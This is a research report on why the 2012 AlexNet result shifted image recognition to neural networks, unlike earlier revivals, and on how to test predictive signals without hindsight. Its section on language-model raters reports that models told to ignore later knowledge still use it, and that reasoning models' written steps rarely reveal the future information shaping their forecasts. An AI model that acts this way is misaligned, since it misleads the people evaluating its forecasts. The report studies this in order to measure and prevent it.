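# Which signals before 2012 set the deep learning breakthrough apart from earlier neural network revivals

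## The 2012 result and the neural network revivals before it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers have worked on them since the 1940s, and enthusiasm has come and gone more than once. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an image-recognition machine with one layer of adjustable connections, made him about as prominent as the founders of artificial intelligence. Interest and funding declined after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of one-layer machines. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical sociology of neural network research*, described a controversy over neural networks that was settled against them in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later.

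Two periods of high hopes followed the reopening, one in the late 1980s and one in the 1990s. In the autumn of 2012, a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), the main yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs, by about ten percentage points. Almost every other entrant soon changed to the same method. The 2012 result led to a *shift*, meaning that within five years neural networks became the usual method in the leading open contest for recognising objects in images, and they stayed so. The two earlier periods were *false dawns*, meaning that they brought high hopes and real results for neural networks but no shift.

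### How a network learns, and what it competed with

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the outputs $y_i$ of units in the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a curve that flattens at both ends:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}}$$

The bottom layer holds the input, for example the brightness of each pixel, and the top layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called "hidden" because the task specifies the input and the desired output but not what their units should represent. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so training means changing them.

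For a long time nobody had a good way to do this for the hidden layers. If the answer is wrong, which of the many weights further down should change, and in which direction? Backpropagation answers that question with the chain rule of calculus. Several groups found it independently. The account that made it famous was by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The program runs an example through the network and compares each output with the desired value $d_j$, which gives an error $E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j (y_j - d_j)^2$. It then works backwards. For a unit in the top layer, the effect of its summed input on the error is

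$$\delta_j = (y_j - d_j)\, y_j (1 - y_j)$$

and the effect of the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ is $\delta_j\, y_i$. The output of unit $i$, one layer down, affects the error through every unit it feeds, so its effect is the sum $\sum_j \delta_j w_{ji}$. With that number in hand the program can repeat the calculation for the layer below, and so on to the bottom. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Repeat over all the examples, many times.

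A convolutional network adds the assumption that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful everywhere else in it. Instead of giving every unit its own weights for the whole image, it applies a single small detector to the image patch by patch and records the response at each position. LeCun, Boser and colleagues built such a network at Bell Laboratories to read postal codes, and described it in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989). In its first layer, 576 units each took input from a different patch of five by five pixels, and all of them shared the same 26 weights. The next layer averaged neighbouring responses, so that a slightly displaced stroke made little difference, and a second round of scanning and averaging picked out larger shapes. The network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 weights to learn, which reduced the number of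 examples needed to set them.

The competing approach relied on hand-designed features. A researcher writes a procedure that turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers. The popular SIFT descriptor, for example, tallies the directions of the edges in the patch. A second procedure condenses the lists for all the patches into one long list. The Fisher vector, for instance, records how the patches differ from a statistical model of typical patches. The system learns from labelled images mainly at the end, when a fairly simple classifier is trained to separate the lists for dogs from the lists for cars. Expert knowledge built into the features doesn't have to be learned from training examples, which matters a lot when there are few. However, the classifier cannot recover any information that the designer's procedure discards.

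### The contest of 2012

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014), the organisers' history of the contest, sets out its rules. Every team received the same set of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored each system on separate test images. A system could make five guesses per image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

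*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports that the Toronto team won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The team called its entry SuperVision, but most people now call the network AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a much larger ImageNet release of 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the contest images reached 16.4%, 9.8 points better than Tokyo, and a single network reached 18.2%, which would still have won by eight points.

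The 2010 contest allows a cleaner comparison, because its test labels are public and all the results are for the same images. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, and the best result published since then with hand-designed features was 25.7%. The network had an error rate of 17.0%.

AlexNet had five convolutional layers, three ordinary layers on top and 60 million weights, and it took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for computer games. Its depth mattered, since removing any one of the middle layers lowered the share of images it identified correctly on its first guess by about two percentage points. Knowledge of computer vision seems to have mattered less. A witness quoted in *Neurons spike back* (2018), a sociological history of the field, recalled that Geoffrey Hinton, who led the team, "didn't know anything" about computer vision.

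Other entrants quickly switched to neural networks. The Toronto team was the first to enter a deep neural network, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. In 2012 it was the only one of six teams in the classification task to use one. A year later, 16 of 18 teams used convolutional networks, judging by the method descriptions in ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013).

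| Year | Classification teams | Teams with a deep neural network | Best top-5 error, contest data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 0 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 4 | 0 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 6 | 1 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 18 | 16 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 36 (all tasks) | almost all | 6.7% |

Counts like these could be misleading if enthusiastic newcomers had replaced the earlier entrants, so the 2013 results of the five teams that lost in 2012 are a useful check. Oxford and Amsterdam switched to convolutional networks. Oxford's error fell from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The Tokyo laboratory kept using Fisher vectors, and its error fell from 26.2% to 24.4%. The other two teams, both with ties to Xerox's European research centre, did not enter. Oxford also submitted its old and new methods separately. A network built from layers of Fisher vectors had an error of 23.1%, a convolutional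 network 17.7%, and the two together 15.2%. This comparison is rather good evidence because the same people tuned both methods.

The 16 teams did not all arrive at their approach independently, though. Krizhevsky had published his code, and several entries followed his design closely. Berkeley's entry was a deliberate reproduction of it. Using a convolutional network also did not guarantee a good result, since Tokyo's team beat three of the network teams with hand-designed features.

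The change came a little later in the contest's detection task, where a system must find and outline every object of 200 kinds. The Amsterdam team won it in 2013 with hand-designed colour descriptors, using a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. By 2014 convolutional networks had taken over there too, and the standard detection score almost doubled in a year. Deep convolutional networks also kept winning the classification task. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, lists ResNet with 3.57% error in 2015 and SENet with 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the classification task because there was little left to measure.

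### The late 1980s

The first of the two earlier revivals, neither of which lasted, began with a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues. It showed that backpropagation could train hidden layers and that the hidden units would come to represent something useful. The problems in the paper were tiny. In one, the network had to tell whether a pattern of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. No single input carries any information about that, so a network without hidden units fails. A network with two hidden units learned the task after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

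In their other, more suggestive example, they described two family trees, one English and one Italian, as 104 facts of the form "this person, this relationship, that person", and trained a network on 100 of them. It completed the remaining four correctly. One hidden unit had come to represent a person's generation and another the branch of the family, although the input did not explicitly include either.

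Three years later, the Bell Laboratories digit reader showed that the method could handle real data. LeCun and colleagues had 9,298 handwritten digits from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office, plus 3,349 printed ones. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the mistakes were on handwritten digits, so the error rate on handwriting alone was about 4.6%. When the system set aside the 9% of handwritten digits it was least sure of, the error rate on the rest dropped to 1%, but this figure is optimistic because the team chose the thresholds using the test set. The team judged its results as good as the best of the time. Postal Service contractors had already done some of the hardest work by locating the postal codes and cutting them into single digits, and about half of the network's errors on the test set came from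 bad cuts.

Other applications also did well, according to Alspector and Dietterich (2020) in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a neural network programme in 1988, and they wrote that evaluations in speech recognition, target recognition and sonar "showed clear superiority". They gave no figures, DARPA supported the article, and Alspector had designed neural network chips in those years, so their statement is limited evidence. Commercial interest was certainly strong. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Neural networks generate interest and innovation in artificial intelligence* put the number of new companies in the hundreds.

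Much of this happened away from the centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh noted that Rumelhart worked in a psychology department and that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. An outsider who asked the leading computer science departments about neural networks in 1988 might have heard very little, good or bad.

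In a prologue added to a reprint of their paper about four years after the contest, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results, had proved very hard to train. Many researchers concluded that starting from random weights could not work, but Krizhevsky and colleagues argued that such networks needed far more labelled data and computation. The difference in scale fits this explanation. The digit reader took in 256 pixels and chose among ten answers, while AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers and chose among a thousand. However, the team gave this explanation after winning with more data and computation, so it is not evidence of what an observer knew in 1989.

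### The 1990s

After field trials, the company NCR built the Bell Laboratories digit reader into its cheque-reading machines in 1996. At one point the system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Lee quoted in Understanding AI. Few machine learning methods were used on that scale at the time.

The best-known version is LeNet-5, which LeCun and three co-authors described in 1998. Six detectors scan an image of 32 by 32 pixels and produce six maps of 28 by 28 responses, which averaging shrinks to 14 by 14. Sixteen further detectors combine these into sixteen maps of 10 by 10, which averaging reduces to 5 by 5. Layers of 120 and 84 units then lead to ten outputs, one for each digit. The network has seven layers and about 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights, and Lee found few other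 differences in the basic design. The winning method had therefore been public for more than a decade, and the design alone would hardly have helped anyone predict that it would win in 2012.

Recurrent networks, another line of work, process a sequence such as speech or text one item at a time and feed their own previous state back in as part of the next input. Rumelhart and colleagues had shown in 1986 how to train them by treating each time step as one more layer, requiring all of these layers to share the same weights, and running backpropagation through the whole stack. But a sequence of a hundred steps becomes a network a hundred layers deep, and backpropagation had difficulty with deep networks. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory, a recurrent design meant to carry information across many steps without losing the error signal on the way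 back.

Meanwhile many researchers turned to the support vector machine, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik presented in its standard form in 1995. In the simplest case there are two classes, with labels $t_i = +1$ and $t_i = -1$, and the aim is to separate them with a flat boundary. Many boundaries may do. The support vector machine picks the one that leaves the widest gap on either side, by solving

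$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

Extensions of the support vector machine allow curved boundaries and a few examples on the wrong side. Training minimizes a bowl-shaped function with one lowest point, so every correct program reaches the same answer. Backpropagation has no such guarantee, and its result can depend on the random weights it starts from.

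In practice, that perhaps should not have counted much against neural networks. Rumelhart and colleagues had said in 1986 that their networks very rarely got stuck in poor solutions, and that adding a few connections usually fixed the problem when they did. But this was evidence from experience, and Alspector and Dietterich said that support vector machines and other statistical methods came to dominate machine learning in that decade because they had better theoretical foundations. They also noted that the support vector machine's guarantee holds only for a given set of input features, which people usually designed by hand. A support vector machine finds the best boundary between the lists of numbers it is given, even if those lists describe the images poorly. Hand-designed features combined with a support vector machine went on to win ILSVRC in both 2010 and 2011.

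Neural networks performed poorly when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, and some researchers left for other projects. By the end of the 1990s, banks were using a neural network every day, but most of the field was working on something else.

### The quiet years and the work of 2006

Lee took an artificial intelligence course at Princeton in 2008 that covered neural networks in one lecture near the end of the semester, and he came away thinking of them as a backwater. Computer vision researchers were even less receptive. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that around 2012 the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. A few groups continued to work on neural networks, mainly those of Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua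 Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Lugano.

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way around the difficulty of training deep networks, which was to train one layer at a time. The bottom layer learns first, from examples without labels. Its only task is to model its input well enough to reconstruct it. For a weight between input unit $i$ and hidden unit $j$, the rule compares how often the two are active together on real data with how often they are active together on the network's own reconstructions:

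$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

Once that layer is good enough, its weights stay fixed and its outputs become the input for the next layer, which learns the same way. A last stage adjusts all the layers together. No error signal has to travel down through many untrained layers, and most of the learning needs no labels, which were scarce in 2006. The resulting network, called a "deep belief net", was still the best example of learning in a system with more than two layers of adjustable weights when DARPA started a new deep learning programme in 2009, according to Alspector and Dietterich.

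The 2006 work may have led directly to the 2012 result in terms of people and morale, since Hinton led both, but it is doubtful that its method did. AlexNet's first training run started from small random weights and used plain backpropagation on labelled images, the procedure many researchers had given up on after the 1980s. The two networks behind the 15.3% figure first trained on extra images, which were also labelled. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pre-training to keep their experiments simple, although they expected it to help.

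## How to set up the test

In 1989, in 1998 and in the summer of 2012, an outsider could have pointed to neural networks that worked and to researchers who expected great things of them, but a shift followed only in 2012. A *signal* is something an outsider could have observed and measured at the time. The test is whether any of five signals looked different in 2012: computing power per dollar, the growth of labelled datasets, results in speech recognition, contest wins and hiring by companies.

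The procedure is to define the outcome, choose the episodes to compare, set the cutoff dates, decide how to measure each signal, and only then collect evidence that was public by those dates. The order matters because someone who has already seen the results can easily adjust these choices to fit them.

### The outcome to predict

A single contest win would be a poor outcome to predict. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems and pointed out that drastic improvements over earlier results are not rare in machine learning. For instance, a 2010 language model beat all its competitors on a task based on the Wall Street Journal. The 2012 win was unusual because the other teams changed their method afterwards and did not change back.

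The outcome is therefore a shift as defined above. If the "usual" method is the one more than half of the teams use, the shift happened in 2013 and lasted until the organisers retired the classification task.

Sevilla and colleagues thought that 2010, rather than 2012, fits the evidence best as the date of the change, because they found each of AlexNet's distinctive features in earlier work. A 2009 network had 100 million weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and a 2010 network had nine hidden layers. Researchers had trained convolutional networks on graphics cards by 2006. Deep networks had also set records on handwritten digits and beaten conventional methods in a traffic sign contest, and between 2009 and early 2012 the leading speech laboratories came to expect major advances from them. The choice of date makes little difference to the paper's estimate of how fast training computation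 grew, since the doubling time is 5.6 months counted from 2010 and 5.7 months counted from 2012.

The start date matters a lot here, because if the shift began in 2010, the speech results of 2010 and 2011 are part of it and cannot also have predicted it. But the argument for 2010 is about when the ingredients were available and when researchers in a neighbouring field changed their minds. Computer vision had not changed yet, since no team entered a deep neural network in ILSVRC in 2010 or 2011. If we define the outcome by one image contest, we can still use the speech results as evidence, and we get a yes-or-no answer that two people can check independently. This outcome is narrow, though, and a signal that predicts a change in one contest might not predict a change in translation or robotics.

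### The episodes to compare

Finding the signals that set 2012 apart requires comparing it with earlier revivals that failed, because things that come before a success may also come before failures. Computers were getting much cheaper before 2012, but also before 1989 and 1998, so anyone who relied on this signal would have predicted three shifts and been right once. Commercial use has the same problem, since vision researchers did not take up neural networks when banks did in the 1990s.

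The test therefore needs to compare three episodes: the late 1980s, the 1990s, and 2009 to 2012. The first two were false starts, but they are good comparisons because they shared a family of methods and some of the same people with the third, and also produced real results. Using a quiet year such as 2003 would make the test too easy, since almost anything would distinguish 2012 from a time when few people worked on neural networks.

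More episodes would help, but they are hard to find. The perceptron years around 1960 are the natural candidate, but there were no open contests or public image collections to count then. Including shifts to other methods, such as support vector machines in the 1990s, would add cases but change the question to how methods replace one another in general. The list may also be missing smaller revivals that led nowhere and that nobody wrote up, in which case it includes too few failures.

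### Cut-off dates and the five-year window

The *cut-off date* is the day after which no evidence counts. The two failed revivals have one each, and the deep learning episode has three, so we can see how early a signal appeared.

| Cut-off date | Among the latest developments before it | Window closes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1989 | Bell Laboratories digit reader | End of 1994 | False dawn |
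| End of 1998 | LeNet-5 | End of 2003 | False dawn |
| End of 2009 | DARPA's deep learning programme | End of 2014 | Shift |
| End of 2011 | Second ILSVRC, won with hand-designed features | End of 2016 | Shift |
| End of August 2012 | Everything up to the eve of AlexNet's win | End of August 2017 | Shift |

The last three rows are one case seen at three moments, so they count once.

The dates are also deliberately biased against 2012. They include the best-known result of each earlier failed revival but exclude AlexNet, so a signal that still distinguishes 2012 has passed a fairly hard test.

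ILSVRC did not exist in 1994 or 2003, so the earlier windows have no list of entrants to count. We can still judge them, because a shift must last to qualify. Hand-designed features were still winning in 2010 and 2011, so even if neural networks had been the usual method at some point in the 1990s, they had not remained the usual method.

The test uses a five-year window because a method needs time to spread through a field, and a prediction with a longer horizon would be of little use to most people. The exact length matters little, since any window from four to fourteen years sorts the five dates in the same way. With a three-year window, the end of 2009 would count as a false dawn, because only one classification team in six used a neural network in 2012. With a fifteen-year window, the end of 1998 would count as the eve of a shift, because the method that had taken over by 2013 was in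 essence a much larger LeNet-5, and the optimists of the 1990s would have been right. The test treats being fifteen years early as being wrong, which is reasonable for an investor or a doctoral student but perhaps not for a historian.

### Measures fixed in advance

Each signal needs a measurable quantity, an expected direction and a threshold, all set before anyone looks up the values. Without these, a signal can fit any outcome, as "industry was interested" does, since it was true in both 1988 and 2012. Every signal is expected to rise before a shift, except speech recognition errors, which are expected to fall.

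| Signal | Measure | Counts as present if |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Calculations per second per dollar of hardware, corrected for inflation | It grew faster in the last five years than in the ten before |
| Labelled datasets | Images in the largest public labelled collection | It grew at least tenfold in five years |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate: words wrongly substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by words spoken | Two independent groups beat the conventional recogniser by a tenth or more on a standard test |
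| Contest wins | Open contests in which a neural network came first | There were at least two wins, on different tasks, in three years |
| Company hiring | Companies hiring neural network researchers or founded to sell the technology | There were more of them than five years earlier |

The thresholds are round numbers, and other round numbers would be just as defensible. Anyone who writes such a table today also knows about AlexNet, so the thresholds are not fully set in advance.

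Sevilla and colleagues faced the same difficulty in separating exceptionally large systems from the rest. They first picked out the large ones by eye on a chart, then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice, settling on 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. They disclosed this and also tried 0.6 and 0.54. The doubling time for the large systems changed from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, so the choice of threshold made little difference. The thresholds in the table need the same disclosure and checks, because a signal that appears at "tenfold" but disappears at "eightfold" is weak evidence.

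### Evidence published by the cut-off date

Results count from their date of publication. An outsider in August 2012 could not have used a result found that spring but first described in 2013. A paper dated only "2012" cannot count until its month of publication is known.

Later works can still help to locate evidence, and can supply calculations that nobody did at the time, as long as all the input numbers were already public. The test excludes recollections, including the explanation that Krizhevsky and colleagues gave after their win for the failures of the 1980s.

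Figures also change after publication. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer contain the original numbers. Price indices and benchmark scores can also be revised, so a publication from the time is better evidence than a modern compilation.

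### The likelihood ratio and its ceiling

The *likelihood ratio* expresses how much a signal should change someone's mind. It is the probability of seeing the signal when a shift follows, divided by the probability of seeing it when none follows:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{shift})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{no shift})}$$

The odds of a shift after seeing the signal are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

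With three episodes the raw proportions are useless. A signal seen before the one shift and in neither false dawn would get 1 divided by 0, which is infinite certainty from three cases. Laplace's rule avoids this by adding one to the count of cases with the signal and one to the count of cases without it. If $k$ of $n$ cases show the signal, its probability is then

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

So a signal seen before the single shift has a probability of 2/3 when a shift follows. If it appeared in neither false dawn, its probability when no shift follows is 1/4, and the ratio is (2/3)/(1/4), about 2.7. The table gives all the possible values, which are original calculations for this report.

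| | In neither false dawn | In one false dawn | In both false dawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen before the shift | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Not seen before the shift | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Even a perfect signal can multiply the odds of a shift by at most 2.7. Someone who gave a shift a 10% chance beforehand would raise that to about 23% after seeing one, which is a real change but still leaves the shift less likely than not.

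The small number of cases also distorts the results. A signal seen in all three episodes should get exactly 1, because it doesn't distinguish between them, but it gets 0.9. A signal seen in none of them gets 1.3. Laplace's rule pulls every estimate towards one half, and it pulls an estimate based on one case harder than an estimate based on two. Differences within the range 0.9 to 1.3 are therefore meaningless.

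The ceiling also depends on the rule. Adding a half to each count instead of one, another common choice, raises it to 4.5. Under Laplace's rule, adding a fourth episode, a false dawn without the signal, raises the ceiling from 2.7 to 3.3. Reaching 10 with a single shift would require thirteen false dawns, all without the signal. Several signals together could raise the ceiling further, but only to the extent that they are independent.

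### How knowledge of the ending gets in

Anyone who runs this test knows which neural network revival succeeded. That knowledge can affect which signals they choose, which sources they find, and how they judge the evidence.

Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper) that people who learned the outcome of an event thought that outcome had been more likely all along. They also changed their minds about which details of the story were relevant. Both effects appeared whether or not the reported outcome was probable, and whether or not it was true. Most participants did not notice these effects, and they overestimated both what they would have known without being told the outcome and what other people had actually known.

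The essay *Hindsight bias* describes one well-known design. Students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 that could have ended in four ways. The experimenters told each of four groups a different ending and told a fifth group no ending. All five then estimated the probability they would have given to each ending. Three of the four groups that were told an ending heard a false one, so knowing the history could not explain a higher estimate for the ending they heard.

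The main danger is that hindsight changes what people find relevant. Someone who knows that AlexNet ran on graphics cards will see a 2006 paper about graphics cards as an early sign of the breakthrough, though a reader in 2006 may have thought it a neat trick.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, of which two failed. Seda and colleagues, who reported one of the failures in 2025, concluded that the original has low replicability. Chen and colleagues reported the successful attempt in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), having repeated one of the 1975 experiments very closely with 890 participants. They also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 participants, for which FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental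 surprises* reports a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

Two other experiments suggest that the bias depends on what people have to judge. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 60.7% when judging in hindsight and 49.5% when told to judge as if in foresight. Those who first judged in hindsight lowered their estimates from 58.9% to 49.2% when the instructions changed, so people can apparently correct themselves if clearly told to. Just warning them about the bias does little. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the opposite of the usual effect, but their memories of their own expectations still moved towards what had happened.

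A researcher may sincerely but wrongly remember that in 2010 they expected the deep learning breakthrough, so written forecasts from the time should take precedence over interviews.

Search-engine date filters do not reliably keep later information out of the sources. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and searched for evidence with the filter set to the day each question opened. Google returned at least one page with major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one that revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had changed since their stated date, some linked to newer articles, and some had the wrong date. Others revealed the answer by omission, such as a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 that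 included no war. The percentages are approximate because a language model scored the pages, and it agreed exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample.

About 46% of the pages contained later information when the cut-off was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because older pages have had longer to change. The cut-off dates for neural networks are 14 to 37 years ago, but much of the evidence is in journals and conference proceedings, where later information isn't added in sidebars.

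Search rankings can reflect later events even when every document is authentic. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A search for neural network papers from 2010 will probably favour the Toronto group for the same reason. The safest remedy is to count every paper in a whole volume of proceedings, though this is tedious.

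The choice of signals is the hardest flaw to fix. All five come from accounts of why the 2012 breakthrough happened, so at least one would be expected to fit. Including hiring, which was clearly strong in the late 1980s too, partly guards against choosing only signals that set 2012 apart. A list of signals that people at the time said they were watching would guard against this better.

### Blind raters and unfamiliar history

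The person who rates whether each signal was present should ideally not know which episode the evidence comes from. An assistant could remove the names and years from each file and give only ratios, such as the factor by which the price of the main input fell in five years. The rater would then apply the thresholds without knowing how the episode turned out.

Specialists would probably recognize the disguised files, so non-specialists are better raters. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) objected that masking text can destroy information. Raters can learn little about why the price fell, for example, from a file without the word "graphics".

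The test can measure how much knowing the outcome affects the ratings. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, gave groups of doctors the same psychiatric case with one of three outcomes: a suicide, a homicide or no adverse incident. The same design would work here, with a third of the raters told that a shift followed, a third told that none did, and the rest told nothing. If the three groups give similar ratings, knowing the outcome is not biasing them much.

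A bolder approach is to ask people who do not know the history to forecast it. A historian of medicine given a file from August 2012 might make a genuine prediction. But the question can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues compared this to a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. Because the visitor comes from before the deadline, they could grade the answer only if it were yes. In one published set of forecasting questions, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% revealed their answers this way, and in another at least 10%. The historian might likewise reason that nobody would ask about neural networks in 2012 unless something had happened. Mixing in files about methods that never succeeded would make that guess less reliable.

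### Language models as raters

A language model could rate thousands of files, a task that would bore human raters. But an ordinary model's training text describes AlexNet's victory many times, so hindsight could bias its ratings.

The simplest approach is to tell the model to forget. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction, which states that the model's memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such an instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions, some settled before the models' training ended and some afterwards. The models should do equally well on both kinds if the instruction works, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics,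 perhaps because heavy news coverage makes an outcome harder to suppress. The instruction may therefore work poorly for AlexNet, one of the most heavily covered events in the field's history.

Checking the model's reasoning does not solve the problem. Models trained to reason step by step had a larger gap than the others, although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to anything after the cut-off date.

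Later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model whose training covered that quarter scored 0.136, and the model whose training didn't cover it scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. The comparison is fair, but it includes only one pair of models.

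Some researchers have tried stronger measures. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose only evidence from before each question's date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) checks the individual claims in a forecast and keeps only those it can verify as old enough. The loss of accuracy varied with how much each task had relied on later information.

Even a faint trace of the answer does a lot of damage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, modelled a leaky forecast $P$ as a mixture of an honest forecast $P_{\text{hon}}$ and the true outcome $Y$, with weight $w$ on the outcome:

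$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y$$

The remaining error is $(1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y)$. Squaring it shows that leakage lowers the Brier score by

$$(P_{\text{hon}} - Y)^2 \; w\,(2-w)$$

With $w = 0.5$ the forecaster already gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer outright, and with $w = 0.3$ about half.

The first factor matters most for this test because it makes leakage largest where the outcome was a surprise. Suppose a forecaster without leakage would have given each episode a 10% chance of a shift. That forecaster's Brier score for 2012 is 0.81, and a leak of $w = 0.3$ improves it to about 0.40. For a false dawn the score without leakage is 0.01, and the same leak improves it by only 0.005. A rater with leakage would therefore look much better than one without it on 2012 but about the same on the false dawns, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the signals worked.

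Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by deliberately putting outcomes into training data. They trained two copies of a model on the same 95 million tokens (word fragments), except that invented news reports about forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. With 64 reports per question, the advantage of the copy trained with outcomes grew from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula fitted most of the range but predicted too large an effect on the hardest questions.

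They also found that a popular check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its training ended, is uninformative. Four out of five leading models failed it on questions whose answers they could not have seen, because a model legitimately has more relevant information about times close to the end of its training. A useful check needs an outside reference, such as a second model known to be free of leakage or a placebo date on which nothing should happen. The placebo test also works for neural networks. If the raters also find signs of an imminent shift in 2003, their ratings are unreliable.

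The cleanest solution is a model trained only on text from before the cut-off date. For each year from 1999 to 2024, He and colleagues built a pair of small models, the earliest using only text published before 2000. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that can follow instructions. The 2009 and 2011 models match two of the cut-off dates, and the 2011 one could also serve for August 2012, though it would miss eight months of text. No model fits the earlier episodes as well. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995, which includes nothing after the end-of-1998 cut-off but is too old to cover LeNet-5. Its text runs too late for the end-of-1989 cut-off, and the models that stop before 1989 stop much too early. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used text from before 1931, and *A Language Model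 from 1913* (2026) has an even earlier cut-off.

Dated models need checking for leaks too. *DatedGPT* (2026), which presents another yearly series, measured how well each model predicts text from different years. For the model that stops in 2020, text becomes steadily harder to predict after that year, as it should. *A Language Model from 1913* used a quiz on 2,344 historical events up to 2025. A right answer about an event after the model's cut-off reveals a leak, but a wrong answer is reassuring only if the model can recall events from before the cut-off. A modern model helped to select the events, so the quiz favours events that the modern model already knew.

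Studies disagree on how much future knowledge matters. When He and colleagues predicted stock returns from news, their dated models did about as well as a much larger modern one, so the advantage from future knowledge was modest. *DatedGPT* reports that future knowledge does inflate performance on a similar task. It found no such pattern in ChronoGPT, one of the two model types that He and colleagues built, and attributes this to ChronoGPT's weak performance overall. Small models may leak less partly because they can do less with what they know, which is also the main reason to doubt them as raters. If the 2011 model predicted no shift, the cause could be weak signals or a weak model, so the model would first have to be tried on other technologies with known outcomes.

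## Computing power per dollar and the arrival of GPUs

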